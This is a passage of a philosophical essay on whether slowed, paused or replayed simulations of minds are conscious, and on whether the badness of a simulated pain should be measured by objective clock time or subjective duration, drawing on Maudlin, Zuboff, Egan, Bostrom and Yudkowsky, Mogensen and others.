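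### How unused possibilities could matter

What would have happened can't change how something tastes now. But the parts at work now may be the same parts that would have responded differently in other circumstances. The girders that hold up a car on a bridge would also hold up a lorry, and they have that strength today even if no lorry ever comes. A second bridge, kept in a warehouse for lorries, also changes what would happen if one came, but it does nothing for the car crossing now. Olympia's copies of Klara, like the second bridge, affect only what would happen in other circumstances.

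Colin Klein's 2008 answer to Olympia is roughly that a system computes because of the dispositions of the material that is actually changing, where a disposition is a property like the fragility of glass. On his view, spare structure isn't needed, and a system can run a program on some inputs even if it would fail on others. A thin piece of metal between motionless gears therefore makes no difference to the computation, because it doesn't alter the dispositions of the parts that are changing.

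Kanai and Ma's intrinsic computational functionalism includes a similar condition. The parts that would respond to a change must be "load-bearing", meaning they help to produce the present state. Their example has two registers, x and y, each holding 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, while y becomes 1 if the old x and the input differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose both start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 1. Then x takes the values 0, 0, 1, 0. If someone resets y to 0 after the first step, x stays at 0 throughout. A device that plays back the recorded values of x would still show 0, 0, 1, 0. The original machine reads and writes y at every step of the ordinary run, so y helps to produce the machine's state even when no one interferes.

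By this test, Olympia's copies of Klara don't count. (Kanai and Ma call the arm the idle part, but in Maudlin's machine the arm moves and the copies are idle.) Maudlin reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks Olympia refutes the view that running a program is enough for a mind, but not the view that a mind depends on how its active parts affect one another. He allows that a brain made of water pipes might be conscious, and that some computational structure might still be necessary, provided the activity itself supports it.

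Suppose the simulated woman's program contains the instruction "If the coffee is above 60 degrees, wait; otherwise, sip", and the coffee is at 50. An optimiser can delete everything that would follow from "wait", and the program will still check the temperature before she sips. If it deletes the check as well, she will sip whatever the temperature. Only the second deletion removes something that was happening, namely the effect of the coffee's temperature on what she does. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on actual causes can therefore call Bishop's second robot conscious but deny that a mere list of actions would be.

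It isn't always clear which parts of a brain are idle, though. Suppose a neuron could have stopped its neighbour from firing but stayed silent. Its silence seems to matter, because it allowed the neighbour to fire. But the copies of Klara also allow the arm to carry on by staying still. The relevant difference may be that the neuron is a living cell that receives signals and maintains a voltage, while the copies do nothing at all. Kanai and Ma's condition needs a distinction like this, which will be hard to state precisely.

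The head that passes over old rows shows that it matters whether we ask what a machine would do or what it is doing. If someone altered a symbol in row 3, the head would write a different row 4 over the old one, and the later rows would change too. By Chalmers's first condition, the head is running the program again. But nobody has altered a symbol, so the head leaves every grain where it was, and no row brings about the next. A view based on actual causes suggests that Data feels nothing this time, though it would suggest the opposite if the head smoothed each spot before stamping it. That is a strange thing for his pain to depend on. The blind man is an easier case, because he produces no rows and wouldn't produce any if the symbols were different.

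### Replayed and scattered brains

The same questions arise for living brains. In a 2022 essay, the neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum imagined recording every neuron's activity while a person has an experience, then making each neuron repeat that activity. If neural activity is enough for experience, the person should have the experience again.

How the equipment produces the replay could matter. In the earlier example, neuron C fires because signals from A and B arrive close together. Suppose a device at C forces it to fire only if it departs from the recording. C never departs from it, so the device never acts, but with the device in place, C would have fired even without A's signal. If consciousness depended only on what would have happened in other circumstances, fitting such devices throughout a woman's brain could make her unconscious even though none of them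 ever acted. It is much more plausible that she would notice nothing, and she could tell us so because she isn't a simulation.

In another version, the device fires C whatever A and B do, and someone has cut the connections between them. C's activity is the same as before, but A and B no longer affect it. This is the brain's equivalent of the copying head, and it is far from obvious that she would still see or taste anything.

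Arnold Zuboff took the idea further in *The Story of a Brain*. In the story, scientists first stretch the connections in a brain. When the signals begin to arrive too late, they cut the connections and fit each neuron with a cartridge that stimulates it at the right moment. Finally, they scatter the neurons across the universe. If the pattern of firing were all that mattered, the experience would continue. Maudlin replies that the scattered neurons don't have the same pattern in any sense relevant to a computational theory, because no neuron affects another.

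Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* describes a mind whose moments are scattered in time as well. Paul Durham runs a simulated copy of himself, which counts aloud while the computer works out the copy's moments at longer and longer intervals, and then in the wrong order. The copy notices nothing. Durham comes to believe that the moments of a mind needn't be connected to one another. They could be bits of dust anywhere in the universe that form a life simply because they fit some pattern.

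As with pauses, the copy's failure to notice anything doesn't show that it has experiences. The order is also a problem, because a program works out each state from the one before. A computer can't normally reach the seventh state without going through the third. To show the seventh first, it has to work out the states in order and then replay them out of order, or find a shortcut that skips some. If it replays them, the scattered version is another copy of a finished log.

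Maudlin imagines a machine that performs one step every thousand years and spends 999 of those years in pieces, scattered far apart. He finds it "exceedingly odd" that such a machine could have an experience, but can't turn that oddness into an objection. Even after such a long pause, the machine's stored state determines what it does next when somebody puts it back together, whereas no moment in Egan's dust determines any other.

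### Whether slowness or copying is the weak step

Someone who thinks that signals must meet within a few tens of milliseconds for a mind to be conscious can reject Salom's argument at Lemma 2, before the beach step. But this doesn't solve the copying problem, because a fast computer could do everything the wooden machine does. It could run the coffee simulation in real time, save every state, and then read the states back at the same rate. The engineers could add a mechanism that recomputes each state without affecting the result, like the gears of the broken head. If the fast run was conscious, they would still have to ask whether the playback was too.

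Anyone who thinks experience depends on how a system's states affect one another can accept that a slow simulation is conscious and deny that a copy made from a log of its states is. In the slow simulation, each state causes the next, however long that takes, whereas each state in the copy comes from the log.

So copying is the weaker step. In the table, the break comes before the gears lose contact with the stamp, at the second head, which works out each new row from the matching old one. If someone smoothed out a symbol in the latest new row, the next new row would be unchanged, even though the head still follows the program's rules and so looks like a computer. Each new row is one step from the old log, and none leads to another. If even the shortest experience takes many steps, the new rows don't contain a chain long enough for one.

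Salom would reply that the old and new rows are identical, so it can't matter which one the head reads. It does seem strange that Data's pain should depend on which row is read. Salom challenges his critics to say exactly which motions of sand and wood are responsible for experience, and how. They can answer the question of which motions by pointing to those through which one state produces the next. Salom relies on the same kind of physical fact when he says that breaking the gears leaves the symbols with no causal connection to the computation.

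They can't answer the second part, because nobody can explain why a chain of causes should hurt, but nobody can explain this for the brain either. Our failure to explain it isn't enough for Salom's argument, which also depends on the claim that the difference between computing and copying could not matter. He supports this claim mainly by showing that the sand ends up the same. But two different processes can have the same result, as when one pupil solves an equation and another copies the answer.

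A functionalist who stops here has to give up a simple version of the theory, on which the right states in the right order are enough for consciousness. That claim was the second premise of the argument from Turing machines for speed independence. But requiring each state to cause the next doesn't make duration matter, since a cause can take a century to have its effect.

### Accepting the conclusion

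One could instead accept Theorem 7 and say that writing down the number produces experience. Salom points out that it would then be wicked to write some numbers and kind to write others as often as possible. Reading the number aloud should also produce experience, because that copies it into sound.

His best objection is about counting. Suppose the number is written in reflective ink and someone switches on a lamp at one end. The light reaches the digits in order, and the reflections copy them. If the lamp flickers, Data hurts his finger again with every flicker. If its colour drifts slightly, the new colour makes another copy, and there is no natural answer to how large a change is enough. Yet it seems there should be a definite number of times Data has been in pain. This may not trouble people who think every world that mathematics can describe exists anyway, since on their view the lamp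 never produced the pain. For anyone else it is a serious problem. A view that requires each state to cause the next avoids the problem, because the light from one digit doesn't produce the next digit.

Another way to accept the theorem is to say that neither the number nor the brain produces any experience. Salom considers this the tidier option, but thinks brief introspection refutes it. He also doesn't think it helps to call experience an illusion, because an illusion of pain differs from an illusion of ice cream, and something about the symbols would still have to determine which illusion it was. Defenders of the illusion view could reply that the illusion is a matter of how a brain represents and reacts to its own states. A number on a beach doesn't react to anything, so they needn't accept that it has the illusion.

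Salom himself rejects the assumption that classical physics is enough. In quantum mechanics, a measurement gives one definite result that nobody could have predicted with certainty, which physicists call collapse. He conjectures that experience arises together with collapse, when new information comes into the world. An android with an ordinary computer for a brain could still be conscious, because the light that enters its cameras isn't determined in advance. A closed, deterministic simulation receives no new information, so on this view the simulated woman tastes nothing even in the fast run. The chain of reasoning then fails at the closed simulation at the latest, before slowness or copying comes up.

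Salom describes these ideas as speculative, and they depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. They don't work on the many-worlds interpretation, for example, which has no collapse. He does use them to reach the expected conclusion about replays, that if somebody forced a system to repeat the states of an earlier run, the second run would have no experiences even if the first had them.

The verdict has an odd consequence for simulations that use random numbers. If the engineers took the numbers from a live quantum source while the coffee program ran, new information would enter at every step, so the conjecture seems to allow the woman to taste her coffee. If they saved those numbers and reran the program with them, she would taste nothing, even though the program would go through the same states by the same steps, each bringing about the next.

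## How long a slowed experience lasts and how much it counts

Suppose a slow simulation is conscious. The engineers run the woman's program a million times slower than a brain, and in her simulated kitchen she scalds her tongue. The pain lasts a minute by her kitchen clock and about 1.9 years by the engineers' clock. An engineer who could stop the program wants to know whether she is suffering for a minute or for nearly two years.

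By our clocks, the pain lasts 1.9 years. *The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, supports this by pointing out that if every process in a person's head slowed down while her experience kept its old pace, she could experience a conversation before she had taken part in it. Likewise, if the woman's pain took only a minute of our time, it would be over days before she had finished saying "ouch". So the pain has an objective duration of 1.9 years and a subjective duration of a minute. Philosophers disagree about which duration determines how bad the pain is for her.

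### The case for subjective duration

People who favour subjective duration are usually thinking of fast minds. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine an emulated brain that runs a thousand times faster than the original and watches the world through a camera. One second of our time is about 17 minutes for the emulation, so it can finish the morning paper and send a few emails while a coffee mug falls to the floor. They distinguish this from a mistaken impression of time. A stimulant can make someone's thoughts race, but it probably does little to the speed of the basic computations in her brain, so she doesn't live through more subjective time.

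"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, proposes that when the length of an experience matters morally in itself, its subjective duration is what counts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky "formulate (but do not argue for)" this principle. One of their examples is a fast emulation sentenced to four years in prison, which raises the question of whether the sentence should be measured in subjective or objective time. The same question arises for a slow prisoner.

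| | A thousand times faster than a brain | A million times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Four years by the calendar | 4,000 years for the prisoner | Two minutes for the prisoner |
| Four years for the prisoner | A day and a half by the calendar | Four million years by the calendar |

If a prisoner ran so slowly that four calendar years felt like two minutes, few people would think the sentence was much of a punishment. But prison is bad partly because it keeps people from what they could have done outside, and a prisoner that slow couldn't have done much in four years anyway. A scald hurts regardless of what else the person could have been doing. The example therefore supports counting by subjective duration more strongly for prison sentences than for pains.

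Shulman and Bostrom (2020) rely on the same idea in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than we do, and perhaps millions. If such a mind fits thousands of subjective years into a calendar year, they say, subjective time seems the right measure of how much it gains from living longer, though they don't argue separately for this measure. A digital mind could then gain more life by paying for faster hardware.

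Tomasik (2011) began an online discussion, *Sentience and clock speed*, by quoting Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In it, Pablo Stafforini suggested that a program contains the same amount of pain at any speed, and that changing the speed changes only how densely the pain fills the time. Tomasik agreed, saying that if an algorithm for happiness has 20 steps, running them matters equally however long they take.

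Measuring experience by the amount of processing rather than by clock time fits the way people count other things that computers do, since a slow computer that adds up a bill does no more adding than a fast one. But each second of the slow run would then have to contain a millionth as much of the woman's pain as a second of the fast run, even though at each point she would call the pain as severe as ever. A defender can answer that severity belongs to a stretch of processing, not to an instant, and that an hour of the slow run contains very little processing. That won't convince someone who thinks of pain as a condition that a person is in, like a fever, because a fever that lasts twice as long is usually worse.

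### Simone's many lives

Mogensen thinks the main support for subjective duration comes from a thought experiment about a woman called Simone. Tiny probes record everything that happens in her nervous system from birth to death. People later use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times. One run takes less than an hour, while another takes decades. The machine carries out the same computations each time rather than just playing back a recording. Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that each run produces a new person with exactly Simone's experiences.

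Many people find it obvious that these lives are equally good, at least as far as good and bad feelings go. Their argument has two parts:

1. Simone and all her copies do equally well in respect of how their lives feel.
2. The best explanation is that the subjective duration of a pain or pleasure determines how much it contributes.

Mogensen accepts that the second claim is plausible if the first is true, but he denies that we have good reason to believe the first. One argument for the first claim is based on the timelessness of Turing machines, which he regards as a gap in the model. The other is that Simone and her copies couldn't tell their lives apart, and that lives nobody could tell apart from the inside must be equally good.

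### Which moments to compare

To say that Simone couldn't tell two runs apart, we have to compare what she knows at corresponding moments in each. If we match moments by a clock that starts with each run, then after half an hour she is middle-aged in the fast run and newborn in the slow one, so the runs are easy to tell apart. If we match moments by how much subjective time has passed, the runs are indistinguishable, but we have assumed that subjective time is the right basis for the comparison. Mogensen admits that matching by the clock begs the question in the other direction.

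Another possibility is to count two experiences as indistinguishable if there is any way at all of pairing off their moments so that the subject couldn't tell the members of a pair apart. This favours neither kind of duration. Mogensen's objection is that it makes some plainly unequal pains indistinguishable. He imagines a mind that exists for one second, feels a constant pain throughout, and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. A second case is exactly like it but lasts two seconds. The rule

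f(t) = 2t

pairs every moment of the shorter pain with one moment of the longer. The experience 0.3 seconds into the first, for example, goes with the experience 0.6 seconds into the second. Within each pair the mind feels the same thing and has no way of knowing which case it is in. Yet the two-second pain seems worse, because it is just like the other at every moment and goes on for twice as long.

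The example shows that pains can be indistinguishable in this sense without being equally bad, but it is less clear that it shows anything about slowing. Suppose the one-second pain takes a thousand steps of computation. The two-second pain might take two thousand steps at the same pace, in which case defenders of subjective duration will agree that it is worse. Or it might take the same thousand steps at half the pace, in which case they will dispute that it is worse.

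They could also pair moments more strictly, by matching the points at which the machine has reached the same step. Simone's runs match perfectly under this rule, and a thousand-step pain doesn't match a two-thousand-step one. But they would need a reason for counting steps instead of seconds. If the reason is that a computation is nothing more than its steps, they are relying on the argument from Turing machines again.

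Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, challenges defenders of subjective duration with an example. Alice feels a constant, unchanging pleasure for an hour and then ceases to exist. Bob has the same hour twice. Chuck has Bob's stream of experience at double speed, so he exists for only an hour, like Alice. If the same stream has the same value at any speed, Chuck's life is as good as Bob's, and presumably twice as good as Alice's. But Alice and Chuck both spend one hour feeling a constant pleasure, and it is hard to say what makes his hour better. Pruss's answer, as the title suggests, is that pleasure and pain are discrete. If they come in separate units, Chuck's hour could contain twice as many as Alice's.

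### Duration as the speed of thought

In his other argument, Mogensen asks what subjective duration could be. He sets aside judged duration, meaning how long someone believes an experience lasted, because a person who has been in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off for her mistake. He then looks for theories of felt duration, meaning the experience of time as passing quickly or slowly.

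One theory tries to explain why events seem to slow down in emergencies. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, although he knew it took a few seconds. Arstila and Phillips explain such reports by supposing that people are aware of events in relation to their own thoughts, which speed up in danger and make events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of the feeling, but he sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts move faster in relation to what is happening around her. Racing thoughts might make a pain more intense, for example by directing her attention to it, but that would not make it longer.

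The case of the slow simulation supports him. In the closed kitchen, the woman's thoughts and her coffee slow down together, so the scald seems to last a minute. If the engineers gave her a live view of the real world, she would see days flicker past, and on this theory time would seem to be rushing. The felt length of her pain would then depend on whether she was watching that view, but it would be strange to think that watching it made the scald less bad.

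*The Subject in Subjective Time* accepts the theory but denies that it makes felt duration unimportant. If only some of a person's thoughts sped up, she would feel that her mind was racing. If the part of her mind that perceives things sped up as well, the world would appear in slow motion, and it would be natural to say that she herself had changed speed. The thesis therefore suggests measuring how much pain happens to a given amount of subject, and not how much fills a given stretch of time:

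total badness = ∫ E(t) · T′(t) dt

Here E(t) is how bad the pain is at time t, and T′(t) is how fast the subject's mind runs relative to the clock. If the scald has a constant badness of 1 and the program runs at the brain's speed, T′ is 1 and the total over 60 seconds is 60. In the slow run, T′ is a millionth and the pain lasts 60 million seconds, so the total is again 60. Without T′, the total for the slow run would be 60 million.

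The formula gives the result that defenders of subjective duration want, but only if T′ belongs in it. According to the thesis, Mogensen's main worry was that people might be their feelings as much as their thoughts. If the subject is her feelings, then both she and her pain last 1.9 years. The thesis concedes much of this but offers an analogy. A brain that uses up a fixed amount of a hormone uses the same amount if it runs slowly. Measuring how much hormone was in use every second and adding up the readings would give a bigger total for the slow brain, but that total would be misleading. Adding up pain moment by moment may be misleading in the same way. That depends on whether pain is like the amount of hormone a brain uses up or like the brain's temperature, which the analogy can't settle.

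### Duration as a number of frames

According to the other theory, experience comes in frames, like a film, and an event feels longer the more frames it takes up. Carla Merino-Rajme defended a version of it in 2014. Some of the evidence for frames comes from an experiment by Herzog and colleagues that Mogensen describes. People watch a stream of vertical lines containing two small shifts in opposite directions. If the shifts come within 450 milliseconds of each other, they cancel out and people see neither. With three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancel. The second and third don't cancel even though they are closer together, which suggests that the visual system processes the first two as one batch and then starts another.

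If frames are the basic units of pain, more frames mean more pain, and Pruss's Chuck is better off than Alice because he has more frames of pleasure. Mogensen objects that a mind without frames also seems possible. If we count its unbroken experience as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second. Counting no frames or infinitely many gives equally absurd results. So the number of frames can't be what makes longer pains worse in general, and anyone who thinks it matters has to explain why.

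He considers two explanations. The first is that more frames let a person feel finer changes in a pain. This could matter if badness is the square of intensity, so that doubling a pain's intensity makes it four times as bad. A pain of intensity 8 followed by one of intensity 2 would then have a badness of 64 + 4, or 68. Someone with coarser frames might feel both as an average of 5, for a badness of 25 + 25, or 50. But the idea that coarse frames average pains this way is a guess, and the explanation doesn't apply to a steady pain.

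The second explanation supposes that people are unconscious between frames without noticing it. Let each burst of pain last x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds. Pain then fills a fraction x/(x + y) of the time. If the bursts come faster but stay the same length, they squeeze out the gaps, and the sufferer is in pain for more of each minute. The most that can happen is that the gaps disappear and pain fills the whole time, which makes it worse by a factor of

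(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x.

If our pain comes in 100-millisecond bursts separated by 100-millisecond gaps, a faster mind could suffer at most twice as much per minute as we do. For a fast digital mind to suffer a million times more per minute, our own pains would have to fill only about a millionth of the time they seem to. Mogensen adds that this explanation doesn't really make subjective duration important, because the pain is worse only when it fills more clock time.

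He applies the bound to fast minds, but the same model implies that slowing a mind need not prolong its pain. With bursts and gaps of 100 milliseconds, a minute of pain at the brain's speed contains 300 bursts, or 30 seconds of actual pain. If a million-fold slowing stretches the bursts and gaps alike, the woman is in pain for half of the 1.9 years. But if only the gaps grow, she is still in pain for a total of 30 seconds, so the slowing makes the pain no worse even on the objective view. In a note, Mogensen acknowledges that someone who accepted this kind of model might deny that Simone's slow runs contain more time in pain.

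### Two brains at different speeds

One reader tried to rescue the argument from computation without mentioning programs or Turing machines. He imagined two identical brains, one running twice as fast as the other, and thought any plausible theory of consciousness and value should give the pleasures and pains in both the same worth.

Mogensen answered that the problem with the Turing-machine argument would recur, because describing the two brains only as a sequence of states again leaves out time, and so can't show that time doesn't matter. He said he had no positive argument that the two brains differ in value, but that people who think they are equal need some other reason, and he had looked for one and not found it. The reader asked what a model without durations would fail to explain about consciousness. Mogensen replied that it would fail to explain that experience unfolds in time, and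 granted that one might doubt whether this matters ethically.

The reader relied on a judgement about the case that many people share, and Mogensen asked for a justification of it, so neither showed that the other was wrong. Mogensen doesn't claim to have established that objective duration is the right measure. In an earlier version of his paper, he gave some credence to the idea that neither kind of duration matters in itself and that something else makes longer pains worse.

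One participant in Tomasik's discussion objected that, given relativity, a pain's objective duration depends on who measures it. Mogensen answers that what counts is the duration shown by a clock travelling with the sufferer. By this measure, the fast traveller's headache lasts no longer than it would have at home, but the slow woman's scald still lasts 1.9 years.

### What slowing does to a pain

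The views differ as follows for a simulated minute of steady pain, leaving aside any gaps in ordinary experience.

| How the program runs | Time by our clocks | Pain on the objective view | Pain on the subjective view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million times faster than a brain | 60 microseconds | 60 microseconds | A minute |
| At the brain's speed | A minute | A minute | A minute |
| Evenly slowed a million times | 1.9 years | 1.9 years | A minute |
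| At normal speed, with long pauses between steps | 1.9 years | A minute, if she feels nothing during the pauses | A minute |

On the objective view, the engineer should stop the evenly slowed program or speed it up, since at full speed the woman would get through the rest of her pain in under a minute. On the subjective view, speeding it up would not help her. Suppose a visitor has also scalded her tongue, badly enough that it will hurt all day, and the engineer can help only one of them today. On the objective view, they have equal claims, because each faces a day of pain if nobody helps. On the subjective view, the visitor should come first, because the simulated woman would feel less than a tenth of a second of pain during a day's delay.

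The objective view also has odd implications for pleasure. A simulated minute takes the same number of operations at any speed, so anyone who wanted the most pleasure from a fixed number of operations should run pleasant simulations as slowly as possible. At one step a century, a minute's enjoyment of good coffee would last six million years. By contrast, Shulman and Bostrom's measure suggests that speed would make no difference to the total.

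Fast minds raise a different problem for the objective view. *The Subject in Subjective Time* uses an example from the cartoon series *Rick and Morty*, an arcade game in which a player lives through decades of another person's life in a few minutes. If objective duration determines how much an experience counts, all the love and grief in that life count as only a few minutes' worth. The thesis compares this with a game that lasts just as long but leaves the player with false memories of having lived those decades. Most people would think the first game mattered far more. Yet the thesis concedes that it can't identify any single moment at which the first player has something the second lacks.

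The differences among living animals are much smaller. Humans stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, whereas Mogensen gives 146 for the pied flycatcher and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. Tomasik quotes theoretical estimates that a mouse's neurons fire on average 3.7 times as often as a human's, though he doubts that firing rates are a good guide to subjective time. If such figures did measure subjective time, they would change how much an hour of an animal's pain counts by a small factor, while the choice of measure for simulated minds could change the answer by a factor of millions.

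### How this bears on whether a slow mind is conscious

Most participants in the dispute assume that the simulated mind is conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky begin by supposing that an emulation could be sentient, and Mogensen assumes that someone experiences every run of Simone's life. His view does not support the claim that a slow mind feels nothing, since slowing can make a pain worse only if the slowed mind still feels it.

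His objection about indistinguishable pains bears on the argument that nobody inside a simulation could notice a change of speed. If two pains can seem the same at every matched moment and still differ in how bad they are, then a difference in length that nobody inside can detect may affect how much an experience counts. But both minds in his example are in pain, so it gives no reason to think that making an experience long enough would end it.

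If ordinary experience has gaps between frames, stopping and starting many times a minute without anyone noticing, then such gaps can't by themselves prevent a slow mind from being conscious. But human experience gives no precedent for pauses within a frame, like those in a machine that rests after every step. Mogensen also warns that the experiments are evidence of sudden changes in what people experience, not of breaks in experience itself.

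If someone thinks there is a 1% chance that the slow mind is conscious and weighs the scald accordingly, it counts for about as much as a week of certain pain on the objective view, and a little over half a second on the subjective view.
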